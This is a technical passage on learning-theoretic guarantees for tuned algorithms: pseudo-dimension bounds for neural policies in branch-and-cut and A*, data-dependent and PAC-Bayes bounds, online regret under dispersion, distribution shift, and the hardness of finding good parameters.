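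Counting the settings that a computer can store gives a much smaller figure. If each weight takes 32 bits, the network has at most 2^5,472 settings, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 5,472 for any number of splits, and about 190,000 instances suffice by the union bound. The theorem gives less than 5,472 only when the solver makes a single decision. Each weight adds about L · M · log₂ ρ to the theorem's bound and 32 to the bound from counting bits, so counting bits always gives the smaller bound for a long search.

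The theorem is loose because step 1 allows for every history that any weights could produce. If the network's scores are path-wise, step 1 can count paths instead. There are at most about (2n)^n of them, as in the earlier count for branching, so for 100 variables M · log₂ ρ falls to about 770 regardless of the number of splits, and the bound is about 265,000. Counting only the states that occur in actual runs can make the bound smaller still.

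The slides present the ReLU result as a scaling law in which the number of training instances should grow in proportion to LW. A third hidden layer of ten units would raise LW from 342 to 843, a factor of 2.5, while the number of stored settings would grow by a factor of 1.6. Both are upper bounds, so they give an amount of data that is enough, which may be more than a larger network needs.

Cheng and Basu measured the difference between training and test averages as N grew, using a network with two hidden layers of ten units. A curve of the form a/√N + b fitted the results with R² above 0.93. As with the Rubik's Cube plot in the previous section, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for the theorem.

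### One configuration for each instance

A network can also choose the algorithm's parameters once per instance, after reading the whole instance and before the algorithm runs. *Sample Complexity of Algorithm Selection Using Neural Networks* covers this design. A fixed encoder turns the instance into a list of numbers, the network maps these to ℓ outputs, and a final function squeezes each output into its parameter's allowed range.

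Suppose that, for every instance, at most Γ polynomials of degree at most γ divide the algorithm's parameter space into regions where the utility is a polynomial of degree at most λ. For ReLU networks, the pseudo-dimension is

O(LW · log(U + ℓ) + W · log(γΓ(λ + 1))).

The number of decisions doesn't appear in the bound because it can only affect Γ, the number of boundaries in the original parameter space, which the proofs in earlier sections have already bounded. For units that output only 0 or 1, the bound is O(W · log(UγΓ(λ + 1))), without the factor L.

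For example, a network with 171 weights could read four features of an integer program and choose the weight μ that mixes two path-wise branching rules. For 100 variables, log₂ Γ is at most about 764, so the bound is about 132,000 for trees of any size. A network of the same size that scores every split has a bound of 2.3 million at 1,000 splits. The second network is more flexible because it can treat two nodes of the same tree differently, while the first applies one μ throughout the tree.

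The encoder strongly affects the bound. For a single Chvátal–Gomory cut on a program with 50 constraints and 100 variables, listing every coefficient gives the network 5,150 inputs, so a network with one hidden layer of ten units has 52,010 weights. For coefficients of the size used earlier, the bound is about 1.3 million, compared with 1,280 for one set of multipliers shared by all instances. An encoder that summarises the program in 20 features reduces the bound to about 18,000, but the network can then respond only to those features. The theorem holds for any encoder fixed in advance, including one that maps programs of different sizes to lists of the same length.

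Khalife and Lodi show that this dependence on the network's size is mostly unavoidable. For a wide range of model classes that map an instance to a cut, learning to minimise tree size takes at least as many instances, up to constants, as learning an arbitrary target function with the same class under squared error. The same holds for learning to choose cuts that close as much as possible of the gap between the relaxation's bound and the true optimum. For neural networks, their lower bounds nearly match the known upper bounds.

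The 2024 paper tested the design on packing problems with 16 items and 2 knapsacks. The tree size jumps as the weights change, which rules out ordinary gradient training, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, with the percentage reduction in tree size as the reward. After training on 5,000 instances, the network's cuts gave smaller trees on 1,000 new instances than the best of 101 weighted sums of efficacy and objective parallelism. Computing the network's cuts took 0.055 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.031 seconds to solve the linear programs that the standard method needs first. The solver ran without its own cuts, heuristics and preprocessing, and the problems were tiny, so the advantage may not carry over to a full solver.

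The uniform bound doesn't explain this success. Even a network with one hidden layer of ten units would have 530 weights here, and with constants of 1 the theorem would require more than 500,000 instances. The evidence that the network generalises comes from the 1,000 held-out instances, which determine its average tree size to within about 4% of the cap with 95% confidence.

### Network heuristics for A*

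Futuhi and Sturtevant bound the pseudo-dimension for A* when a neural network supplies the heuristic. They still assume a fixed graph with unit edge costs, and the network outputs one of ℓ whole-number values for each state.

Futuhi and Sturtevant's simplest result doesn't depend on the network. If each of *n* states can take ℓ possible values, there are at most ℓ^n heuristics, so the pseudo-dimension is at most n · log₂ ℓ. They write this as O(n), treating ℓ as a constant, or O(m) for a pattern database with *m* entries. For the corner pattern of the Rubik's Cube, with 88 million entries and values from 0 to 11, the bound is about 316 million, compared with 5.8 billion from the earlier bound of order m · log n.

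A second result replaces the size of the graph with the size of the network:

O(LW · log(U + ℓ) + W · log(ℓ·|B|·(L + 1))).

B is a set of states that forms part of the network's input for each instance. Futuhi and Sturtevant collect it by searching from the start to the goal with the true distances as the heuristic. In their proof, they conclude that if all comparisons between states in B have the same results, A* performs identically.

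But a search with the true distances visits few vertices, and a search with a learned heuristic can visit others. Suppose the start leads to *a* and *b*, *a* leads to the goal, *b* leads to *c* and *d*, *c* leads to the goal, and *d* leads only to *c*. With the true distances, A* explores only the start and *a*, so B contains only the start, *a*, *b* and the goal. Suppose two learned heuristics both assign 5 to *a* and 0 to *b* and the goal. They agree on all of B (the start's value doesn't affect the search), and both lead A* to explore *b* next. If the first assigns 0 to *c* and 3 to *d*, A* explores three vertices. If the second assigns 3 to *c* and 0 to *d*, A* explores four. The number of explored vertices therefore varies within a single region of the proof.

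The construction has two other problems. Collecting B requires the true distances, which the learned heuristic is supposed to replace, so the network's input for a new instance isn't available until someone has solved that instance. The proof also gives the network one input per instance, whereas A* evaluates the network at every state it reaches.

Counting the heuristics directly avoids all three. On a fixed graph with a fixed goal, the network has *n* possible inputs, one for each state. Its hidden layers divide weight space into regions as before, and within each region the signs of at most about nℓ²/2 polynomials determine which value each state receives. The number of different heuristics is therefore finite, and its logarithm is of order LW · log(nU) + W · log(nℓ). This is larger than Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound, mainly because log *n* is now multiplied by L, but it still grows only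 logarithmically with the number of states.

For the networks they trained, the file size gives a tighter bound on the pseudo-dimension. The corner network takes up 1.89 megabytes in 16-bit precision, or about 15 million bits, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 15 million. The first term of their formula alone exceeds this for a network of that size with at least two hidden layers and more than 1,000 units. By the union bound, about 520 million training instances are enough to keep the gap within a tenth of the cap. That is far fewer than the table-based bounds require, but still six times the number of entries in the table that the network compresses.

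### Goals that change

Sakaue and Oki handle varying goals by giving each goal its own list of values. They analyse the instances for each goal separately and take a union bound over the *n* possible goals, which replaces δ with δ/n and adds only a term of order log *n* to the sample size.

For GBFS on 100 vertices with the usual ε and δ, the number of training instances rises from about 18,400 to 18,600. Each goal needs its own 18,600 instances, because instances for one goal give no information about the values for another. Covering all 100 goals takes about 1.9 million instances, and a goal without training data has no guarantee.

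The total is similar if starts and goals are drawn together from a single distribution. Any shattered set then splits into groups that share a goal, and each group is at most as large as the pseudo-dimension for one goal, which is at most 524. The combined pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 52,400.

A network that reads features of both the state and the goal shares its weights across goals. Futuhi and Sturtevant give the first generalisation bound for this case, in which the number of states joins |B| inside the logarithm:

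O(LW · log(U + ℓ) + W · log(ℓ·|B|·n·(L + 1))).

The proof has the same problem with B. The direct count extends easily, because the network has at most n² possible inputs, one for each pair of a state and a goal, and log(n²) is only twice log *n*. The bits argument doesn't change, because a network has the same number of settings regardless of the number of goals. For the Rubik's Cube, log₂ *n* is about 65, so the extra factor in the formula adds more per weight than the 16 bits that store the weight.

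Varying the goal therefore requires many more training samples unless the goals share parameters. But the guarantee for shared parameters only covers average performance over goals, so a network can still do badly on a depot that is rarely the goal.

### Graphs of different sizes

Cheng and Basu's theorem also covers A* with a feature-based heuristic, although their paper applies it only to branch-and-cut. The state is the graph, the open and closed lists, and the path costs found so far. The candidates are the open vertices, and a vertex's score is minus the sum of its path cost and its heuristic value. The path cost doesn't depend on the weights, so the score is piecewise polynomial whenever the heuristic is. Every vertex of every instance has its own features, so instances no longer need to share a vertex set, and *n* can be the size of the largest graph.

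M is the number of vertices that A* explores. Without reopening, M is at most *n*, and there are at most *n* candidates, so the pseudo-dimension bound for a ReLU heuristic is of order LW · (n log n + log U). With reopening, M can grow like 2^n, and the bound becomes useless unless a time-out limits the search.

*Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* points out that the total number of states can replace the number of histories. This makes a large difference for A* with reopening, because many histories lead to the same state. If every edge costs 1, each vertex is either unreached or on one of the two lists with one of at most *n* path costs, which gives at most (2n + 1)^n combinations. The logarithm is again of order n log n, however often the search reopens vertices. (The parent pointers affect the path returned but not the order of exploration,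 so they can stay out of the count.)

Sakaue and Oki's method of comparing vertices and path costs reduces the count much further, to about n³ comparisons per instance with unit edge costs, regardless of the order in which they arise. Combining this with the region count for ReLU networks gives a pseudo-dimension of order LW · log(nU) + W · log n. Neither paper states this bound, but it follows from their arguments.

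The table applies these counts to the network with 171 weights, which now takes four features of each vertex as input, on graphs where every edge costs 1. All constants are 1.

| What the proof counts | 100 vertices | 1 million vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Histories, without reopening | 230,000 | 6.8 billion |
| Histories, with reopening | 3 × 10^33 | more than 10^301,000 |
| States, with or without reopening | 260,000 | 7.2 billion |
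| Vertices and path costs | 7,200 | 18,500 |
| Settings of 32-bit weights | 5,472 | 5,472 |

With one learned value per vertex, GBFS on a million junctions needed about 640 million training instances. With this network, the estimate for A* is about 1.9 million when counting vertices and path costs, and about 190,000 when counting stored weights.

The result for vertices and path costs also holds when edge costs are whole numbers up to a limit, and the bound then depends on the logarithm of that limit. With arbitrary costs, the number of possible path costs is again factorial, and the bound contains a term of order W · n log n. Counting bits also avoids that term, but it does not show how the network's architecture or the type of graph affects generalisation.

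## Tighter bounds and changing distributions

The uniform convergence theorem assumes that the training instances are independent draws from a distribution D, that new instances come from the same D, and that utility never exceeds H. It assumes nothing about D itself, so its bound must hold for the worst possible distribution. Information about D, even if it comes only from the training set, can shrink the bound a great deal. If any of the three assumptions fails, the theorem no longer applies, and a guarantee needs another assumption in its place.

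### Measuring richness on the training instances

The *empirical Rademacher complexity* measures how well a family of algorithms can match random noise on the instances at hand. Toss a fair coin for each training instance, and let σ_i be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity is

R̂ = (1/N) · E[max over ρ of σ₁·u_ρ(x₁) + … + σ_N·u_ρ(x_N)],

where the expectation is over the coin tosses. On the first two knapsack instances, the greedy family has three behaviours, with total values (6, 10), (10, 10) and (10, 5). For the signs (+, +), (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −), the largest signed sums are 20, 5, 4 and −15. They average 3.5, so R̂ is 1.75. A single fixed configuration gives 0, because its signed sums cancel out. A family that could pick either value on each instance independently would give 2.25.

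With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every configuration is at most 2R̂ + 3H · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). R̂ is usually impractical to compute exactly, but it can be bounded by counting the different lists of utilities that the family produces on the training instances. If there are at most *m* such lists, R̂ is at most H · √(2 ln m / N).

Cheng and Basu use this for learned search policies in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*. Their worst-case proof allows for every history that could arise before the cap on the number of decisions. The data-dependent version instead uses Q(x), the number of different pairs of a state and a candidate that can arise on instance *x*. To be valid, this count has to cover the runs of all possible weights, not just one run. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and W weights, the main term of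 the bound is

H · √(2(L + 1)W · ln(Q(x₁) + … + Q(x_N)) / N).

For the network with 171 weights and two hidden layers, choosing among 100 variables at each split, with a cap of 1,000 splits and a million training instances, the worst-case count gives R̂ ≤ 2.2H, which is useless. If every training instance is so easy that the search ends within three splits whatever the weights, each instance has at most 100 + 100² + 100³ pairs, about a million, and the bound falls to 0.17H.

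This bound depends on a sum inside a logarithm, so one hard instance with 100^1,000 pairs outweighs all the others and returns the bound to its worst-case value. Leaving hard instances out of the count fixes this, since each one can raise R̂ by at most H/(2N). If 1% of the instances are hard, the bound grows by 0.005H. Computing Q is still difficult, because listing every state reachable under some choice of weights takes far more work than running the solver once.

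### Dual functions that are nearly simple

Tree size as a function of a branching weight may have thousands of tiny steps and still be almost flat. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration*, replace each dual function with a simpler one, such as a function with at most *j* constant pieces. They prove that R̂ for the original family is at most R̂ for the simpler family plus the average, over the training instances, of the largest distance between a dual function and its replacement. This holds because replacing a dual function changes each term σ_i · u_ρ(x_i) by at most that largest distance, for every ρ and either sign σ_i.

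Simplifying further lowers the first term and raises the second, and the best *j* balances the two. With H = 1 and 1,000 instances, the counting bound on R̂ is 0.169 for functions with 1,600 pieces and 0.135 for functions with ten. Ten pieces therefore give a better bound if the average error is below 0.034. With 100,000 instances the difference is just 0.003, because the bound depends on the number of pieces only through its logarithm.

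Balcan and colleagues tested the bound for learning the weight that mixes two variable-selection rules in CPLEX, using combinatorial auctions with about 200 or 400 variables. The utility was tree size divided by the cap on tree size. They computed the dual functions of 6,000 random instances and found the best approximation with *j* pieces for each *j* up to 1,600. The dual functions generally had no more pieces than that, whereas the earlier theory allowed n^(2(κ+1)) pieces for *n* variables and a cap of κ nodes.

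| Auction generator | Rules mixed | Reduction in instances for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "regions" | larger drop, smaller drop | 700 times |
| "arbitrary" | larger drop, smaller drop | 500 times |
| "arbitrary" | product of drops, SCIP's 5/6 mixture | 250 times |

In the first row, the new bound needs about 100,000 instances and the old one needs 70 million. The old bound becomes better at about 100 million instances. The new bound can't fall below 0.05 in this experiment, because estimating the approximation error from 6,000 instances adds that much uncertainty at any N.

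Most of the improvement comes from counting the pieces that actually occur rather than from approximating them. Balcan and colleagues' bound was at most four times smaller than one based on the largest number of pieces in the training set. The factor of 700 also depends on the baseline. For path-wise rules with 400 variables, counting paths as in the discussion of branch and bound gives about 2.3 million instances, which is about 23 times the new bound.

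The approximation has to be close at every parameter value. To see why, suppose the binary-digit family is confined to a narrow window. For ρ between 0.500 and 0.501, the utility on instance *i* is the *i*-th binary digit of ρ's position within the window, and for every other ρ it is ½. The distance between each dual function and the constant ½, averaged over ρ from 0 to 1, is at most 0.0005. Yet the family shatters arbitrarily large sets, and R̂ is ½ for any number of distinct instances. A tuner who maximises the training average will choose a value inside the window, because the average can reach 1 only there. Balcan and colleagues use cosine waves instead of digits to prove the general result that closeness on average, however tight, guarantees nothing in the worst case.

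### Instances that arrive one at a time

A firm may have to choose a configuration each day before it sees that day's problem, and the problems may follow no fixed distribution. Online learning theory measures these choices by their *regret*, the total utility of the best single configuration in hindsight minus the total utility of the choices made. A good method's regret grows more slowly than the number of instances T, so its average regret per instance tends to zero.

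Gupta and Roughgarden prove that no method can achieve this for greedy independent-set rules, which take vertices in order of weight/(1 + degree)^ρ. For any interval of ρ, they build a graph on which the rule finds a set of weight 1 if ρ lies inside the interval and a set of weight near 0 otherwise. Nearly all the weight belongs to a large group B of light vertices. If ρ is too small, the rule first picks a heavy vertex joined to all of B, which rules out B. If ρ is too large, it first picks low-degree vertices that rule out B piece by piece.

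The adversary presents graphs with nested intervals, where each interval is a random piece of the previous one and *n* times narrower. Even a learner who knows all earlier intervals has only about a 1/*n* chance of choosing a ρ in the next one. But some ρ lies in all of them and scores 1 every time, so the regret is close to T. The same family of graphs is easy to learn from independent draws.

The breakpoints in this sequence get closer and closer together. With 100 vertices, the tenth interval has width 10^−20. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) defines a condition that excludes such crowding. A set of dual functions is *(w, k)-dispersed* if every ball of radius *w* in parameter space contains discontinuities of at most *k* of them. The first knapsack instance has a breakpoint at 0.45, the second at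 0.71, and the third at 0.25 and 0.60, so the three instances are (0.05, 1)-dispersed and (0.1, 2)-dispersed.

Suppose there are *d* parameters in a ball of radius R, and that between discontinuities the utility changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the learner sees the whole dual function after each instance, it can draw the next configuration at random with probability density proportional to exp(λ · total past utility), for a suitable λ. The expected regret is then of order

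H · (√(T·d·ln(R/w)) + k) + T·L·w.

Every configuration in the ball of radius *w* around the best one has nearly the same total utility. Moving from the best configuration to another in the ball loses at most H on each of the at most *k* instances whose utility jumps there, and at most Lw on each of the others. Without dispersion, the good region could be too small to find. The logarithm comes from the ball's share of parameter space, (w/R)^d. A lower bound of Balcan and colleagues shows that the terms √(Td · ln(1/w)) and *k* are unavoidable in the worst case.

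With its constants set to 1, the formula gives an average loss of 0.03 per instance after 10,000 instances and 0.0035 after a million. These figures are for one parameter between 0 and 1, piecewise constant utilities, H = 1, w = 1/√T and k = √T.

To see the whole dual function, a learner must know how every configuration would have performed, which for a slow solver may take far more computation than solving the instance. A learner that sees only the utility of the configuration it used can run a standard method on a grid of spacing *w*. With suitable dispersion, its regret over T instances with d parameters grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per instance after a million instances is 0.01 for one parameter and 0.32 for ten.

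Dispersion requires some source of randomness. For greedy knapsack, it holds with high probability if the item values have distributions with bounded density and are independent of the sizes. For some algorithms that round the solution of a relaxation at random, it holds for any instances, because the algorithm's own random choices spread out the discontinuities. Gupta and Roughgarden had earlier shown that a little random noise in the vertex weights, even if only in the low-order digits, is enough to make the regret per instance small, though not to make it vanish. The 2017 paper applies dispersion to greedy algorithms, rounding, auctions and pricing, but not to tree search, where a change at the root can move all later breakpoints.

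Dispersion also helps when instances are drawn independently. It ensures that each configuration has a neighbour on a grid of spacing *w* that behaves almost identically on all but *k* instances. This finite grid therefore approximates the whole family closely enough to bound R̂.

### Running time without a fixed cap

Tuners often want to minimise mean running time, which has no natural upper limit and can be dominated by rare slow instances. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2018) point out in *LeapsAndBounds* that, with such instances, any procedure guaranteed to find a near-fastest configuration may itself take unlimited time.

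Their goal, which Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier introduced in 2017, therefore ignores a small share of slow instances. Let OPT be the lowest mean running time of any configuration. A configuration is *(ε, δ)-optimal* if, for some timeout, at most a share δ of instances run past it and the mean running time, capped at that timeout, is at most (1 + ε) · OPT. (Here δ is a share of instances, not a failure probability.) The user no longer has to choose H, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long the slowest instances take.

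The procedure of Weisz and colleagues starts with a low guess θ for OPT. It runs every configuration on the same *b* random instances, with a timeout of 4θ/(3δ) per run and a total budget of bθ per configuration. A configuration that exhausts its budget must have a mean above θ, so the procedure can stop testing it. If any configuration finishes with a mean below θ, the procedure returns the fastest one. Otherwise it doubles θ and starts again.

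For *n* configurations, the total time is of order OPT · n/(ε²δ), up to a logarithmic factor, and the 2017 paper proves that no procedure can do better in the worst case. The constants are large. For 100 configurations, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the first round alone uses about 111,000 instances.

Much of this work is unnecessary when most configurations are clearly bad. The algorithm in *Procrastinating with Confidence* (Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues, 2019) keeps a lower confidence bound on each configuration's mean running time and always continues with the configuration whose bound is lowest. Runs that time out go to the back of a queue with twice the timeout. The total time is a sum over configurations, and a bad configuration i contributes OPT/(ε_i²δ_i), where ε_i and δ_i describe how far it is from optimal. Suppose there are 100 configurations and the target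 is ε = δ = 0.1. If 99 of them fail even the loose standard ε_i = δ_i = 0.5, the sum is about 1,800 · OPT, ignoring logarithms, compared with 100,000 · OPT when every configuration gets the full test.

In one example, one configuration takes 100 milliseconds on every instance and another takes 1,000. The 2017 procedure runs both for over half an hour before it can tell them apart, while the new one needs less than two minutes. On recorded running times for 972 configurations of the solver minisat and 20,118 instances, the new procedure found a configuration in the top 1% after about ten days of processor time. LeapsAndBounds took at least 100 days for every tested pair of ε and δ. The user doesn't have to fix ε and δ in advance, because the guarantee keeps tightening as the procedure runs.

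These procedures assume independent draws but no relation between configurations, so they do not use piecewise structure. For continuous parameters, they test a random sample of configurations. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one of the fastest 1%, but it will probably miss good settings that occupy only a thousandth of the parameter space. *Learning to Optimize Computational Resources* (2019) constructs a finite set that provably contains a near-optimal configuration from an infinite space. A procedure for finite sets can then choose from it.

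*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) presents COUP, a procedure that searches infinite parameter spaces by adding random configurations as the search proceeds. COUP also replaces mean running time with a user-defined utility between 0 and 1, which might be 1 for any run under a second and fall to 0 at a deadline. This limits how much a very slow run can affect the average.

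These procedures long performed much worse in practice than heuristic tuners without guarantees. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) improved one of them, COUP, with tighter confidence bounds and a model that predicts promising configurations. Half of the new configurations still come from random sampling, which preserves the guarantee. In tests with four satisfiability solvers and 20 instance sets, the new version performed about as well as SMAC, the leading heuristic tuner.

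Unlike uniform convergence, these guarantees cover only the configuration that the procedure returns. But they also bound the computing time spent on tuning, which uniform convergence does not.

### Guarantees for a randomly drawn configuration

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting behaviours by giving up on a guarantee for each single configuration. The designer chooses a probability distribution P over configurations before seeing the data (the prior) and another, Q, afterwards (the posterior). A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

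expected utility under Q ≤ training average under Q + H · √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

Both averages are over configurations drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P.

Suppose P is uniform over branching weights between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform over an interval of width 0.01 that did well in training. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and with 1,000 instances and δ = 0.05 the error term is 0.077H. For an interval of width 10⁻⁶, it is 0.10H. The error term doesn't include the number of variables, the size of the tree or the number of breakpoints. The uniform bound for a branching weight needed hundreds of thousands of instances to give a similar error.

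The guarantee covers a weight drawn at random from the interval, so a single weight inside it may do much worse. If the good weights form a very narrow band, an interval wide enough to keep KL small also includes bad weights, which raises the training average. In the window example above, matching the digits for all N training instances requires an interval of width about 2^−N. KL is then at least 0.69N, and the error term stays above 0.58H however large N is.

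Most of this work concerns optimisation methods with learned step sizes, not tree search. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, use exponential families of distributions to prove bounds for unbounded losses. Their method lets the designer trade the probability of convergence for speed, so a learned algorithm may fail on a few instances but run faster on the rest. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) develops the approach into a practical training procedure.

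*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) trains the optimiser by minimising the bound itself, so training accepts a larger KL only in return for a better training average. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (2024) also trains on the bound and uses data to choose the prior. Placing the prior near good configurations lowers KL, but the bound must then account for the prior's dependence on the data, for example by leaving the instances used to choose the prior out of the training average.

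### A different distribution at test time

All the guarantees for independent draws apply only to the distribution that produced the training data, and a parameter that works well there can perform badly elsewhere. For example, one branching weight suited several problem families but tripled the tree size on another.

If a change of distribution moves at most a fraction τ of the probability between instances, the expected utility of every configuration changes by at most τH. The earlier guarantee of 2ε + γ becomes 2(ε + τH) + γ, and more training data doesn't reduce the τH term. Suppose a tuner trains only on knapsack instance 1 and picks ρ = 1, which has a perfect training average of 10. If one future instance in ten is instance 2, the expected value falls to 9.5, although ρ = 0.5 would still score 10. When a path-finding firm moves its depot, every instance changes, so τ is 1 and the bound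 is too large to be useful.

Another bound holds even when costs have no cap. If no instance becomes more than B times as likely as before, the expected cost of any configuration grows by at most a factor of B. To use either bound, the designer must know how much the distribution has changed. Without knowing this, the designer can still choose among saved configurations by using a sample from the new distribution as a held-out set.

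*Distributionally robust* methods prepare for a shift by training to minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions near the training data. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this idea to bound the performance of fixed gradient-based optimisation methods. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, use it to learn the step sizes. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Their method is ERM when the allowed distance is 0, and it designs for the worst case when that distance is very large.

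Their theorem shows that, with high probability and for all step sizes at once, the worst expected loss within the radius is at least the true expected loss. The same bound covers any shifted distribution within the radius. The radius that the proof requires shrinks very slowly as the number of instances *N* grows, roughly like N^(−1/q), where *q* grows with the square of the number of steps. For a method that takes ten gradient steps, *q* is 89, so halving the radius takes about 6 × 10^26 times as many instances. Ranjan and colleagues therefore choose the radius by cross-validation in their experiments, and the theorem doesn't directly cover that choice. The learned methods did better than both ordinary ERM and worst-case design on shifted test problems in logistic regression, sparse regression and linear programming.

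This approach depends on structure that search algorithms lack. Ranjan and colleagues summarise each run by a table of its gradients and function values. The loss is linear in this table, and the set of tables that possible runs can produce is convex. In tree search or greedy knapsack, a tiny change to an instance can flip a comparison and change the whole run.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds the excess loss of robust methods on the actual target distribution. It argues that earlier bounds covered either unchanged distributions or the worst case within the radius. It analyses both the worst-case approach and a variant that limits how fast the loss can grow with distance from the training distribution. These results come from general learning theory, and applying them to tuned search would require a useful distance between instances, which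 many problems don't have.

Two other papers from 2026 study learned solvers directly. *L2O-CCG* (2026) analyses a learned optimiser for planning under uncertainty when the parameters describing the uncertainty move outside their training range. Its convergence guarantee matches that of a standard gradient method except for extra terms that appear whenever the search path crosses a boundary between smooth pieces.

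*A2DEPT* (2026) reports only measurements. It uses a language model to evolve complete solvers for vehicle routing with delivery deadlines, and tests them on customers placed in clusters, at random, or in a mixture of both. The solver evolved on clustered customers had an average gap of 23% on clustered instances, 33% on random ones and 29% on mixed ones. Across all combinations, the gap on a new layout was at most about 1.5 times the gap on the original one. No theorem predicts that ratio, and the three layouts cover few of the ways a routing problem can change.

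## Finding parameters that perform well

More training instances reduce the ε in the guarantee of 2ε + γ, but they do not reduce γ, the gap between the chosen configuration's average performance on the training instances and the best average in the family. γ depends on how the tuner searches. It can stay large if the tuner tests only a fixed list of values, if an exact search takes too much computation, or if the tuner trains on a proxy for the performance that matters.

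### A grid can miss every good value

A simple way to tune a single weight is to try a fixed grid of values and keep the best. SCIP's default branching weight, for example, was the best of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Balcan and colleagues prove that any such grid, however fine, fails on some distribution of integer programs.

The proof uses two kinds of program. The first, described earlier, joins a short equation to a long one. Its tree is tiny when the weight is below a threshold and exponentially large above it, and the threshold can be set anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2. The second kind has a large tree below its threshold and a tiny one above.

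Given a grid, pick two numbers a < b between 1/3 and 1/2 with no grid point from a to b. Let D produce a mirror-image program with threshold a half the time and an original program with threshold b otherwise. For 100 variables the tree sizes are:

| Weight | Program with threshold a | Program with threshold b | Expected tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| below a | about 14 million | constant | about 7 million |
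| between a and b | constant | constant | constant |
| above b | constant | 2.8 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^14 |

We can use a = 0.35 and b = 0.45 for SCIP's five values, and a = 0.401 and b = 0.409 for a grid with steps of 0.01. The solver builds the same tree whatever rule it uses to choose the next leaf, because neither program has a solution to prune with.

Uniform convergence still holds here, so the training average at every grid point is close to its expected value, which is about 500,000 nodes with a cap of one million. But every grid point performs badly, and the shortfall γ is about half the cap.

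The distribution in the theorem is chosen after the grid. If the distribution is fixed first, a fine enough grid has a point between a and b, but the tuner can't know how fine it has to be. Testing random parameter values has the same weakness. A grid is safe when the jumps of different instances are spread out, as the dispersion condition requires.

### Testing every behaviour instead

Tree size is piecewise constant in the weight, so a tuner can use the training instances to determine which values to test. The method of Balcan and colleagues performs exact ERM by computing the whole dual function of each training instance, averaging these functions, and picking a weight where the average is lowest.

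To find the pieces, the solver records at each node the interval of weights around the current one for which the chosen variable has the highest score. The tree stays the same on the intersection of these intervals, so the next run can use a weight just past its end. In the example above, tree size changes at a on one program and at b on the other. Together, the two breakpoints divide the weights into three intervals, and the method finds the middle one however narrow it is.

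The method needs one solver run for every different tree. The worst-case bound for 100 variables was 10^1,690 intervals, which would make the method infeasible. But on the auction problems described earlier, the dual functions generally had at most 1,600 pieces. For 100 training instances, that is up to 160,000 runs, compared with 10,100 for a grid of 101 points.

The same idea works when the pieces aren't constant. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. As λ changes, the fitted weights move along straight lines until one of them becomes zero or stops being zero, so the squared error on validation data is a quadratic function of λ on each segment. Sharma shows that if the segments are known for every training task, a tuner can split the range of λ wherever any task's segment ends and minimise one quadratic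 on each resulting interval, in time polynomial in the number of segments. That number is usually manageable, but for specially built data with *p* weights it reaches (3^p + 1)/2, or about 1.7 billion for 20 weights.

### Choosing one cut for many programs

Enumeration is infeasible when there are too many regions, and sometimes no other method can replace it. Sharma proves this for the problem of deciding whether some choice of multipliers for a Chvátal–Gomory cut lets the solver finish every training program at the root. The multipliers are the same for all training programs. The solver adds this one cut at the root and then branches as usual, without preprocessing or further cuts.

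This problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody knows one for any of them. The proof translates one of these, 3-SAT, into a tuning problem. A 3-SAT formula has T true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*". The task is to find values that make every clause true.

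Each variable gets two multipliers, one for the variable and one for its negation. A multiplier between 1/8 and 1/7 stands for "false", and one between 1/4 and 2/7 stands for "true". The training programs enforce this encoding, and each has a single unknown *x* that must be 0 or 1. For example, one program maximises *x* subject to 8x ≤ 1. Its relaxation has the optimum 1/8, and the true optimum is 0. Multiplying the constraint by *u* and rounding both sides' coefficients down gives the cut ⌊8u⌋·x ≤ ⌊u⌋. If 1/8 ≤ u < 1, the cut forces *x* to 0 and the tree has one node. Otherwise the tree has three.

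| Training program | Tree has one node when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| maximise x, 8x ≤ 1 | the multiplier is at least 1/8 and below 1 | rules out values that are too low |
| minimise x, 7x ≥ 4 | the multiplier is above 0 and at most 1/7, or above 1/4 and at most 2/7 | leaves only "false" and "true" |
| maximise x, 3x ≤ 2 in two rows | the two multipliers add up to at least 1/3 and less than 1/2 | makes exactly one of a variable and its negation true |
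| maximise x, 2x ≤ 1 in three rows | the three multipliers add up to at least 1/2 and less than 1 | makes at least one part of a clause true |

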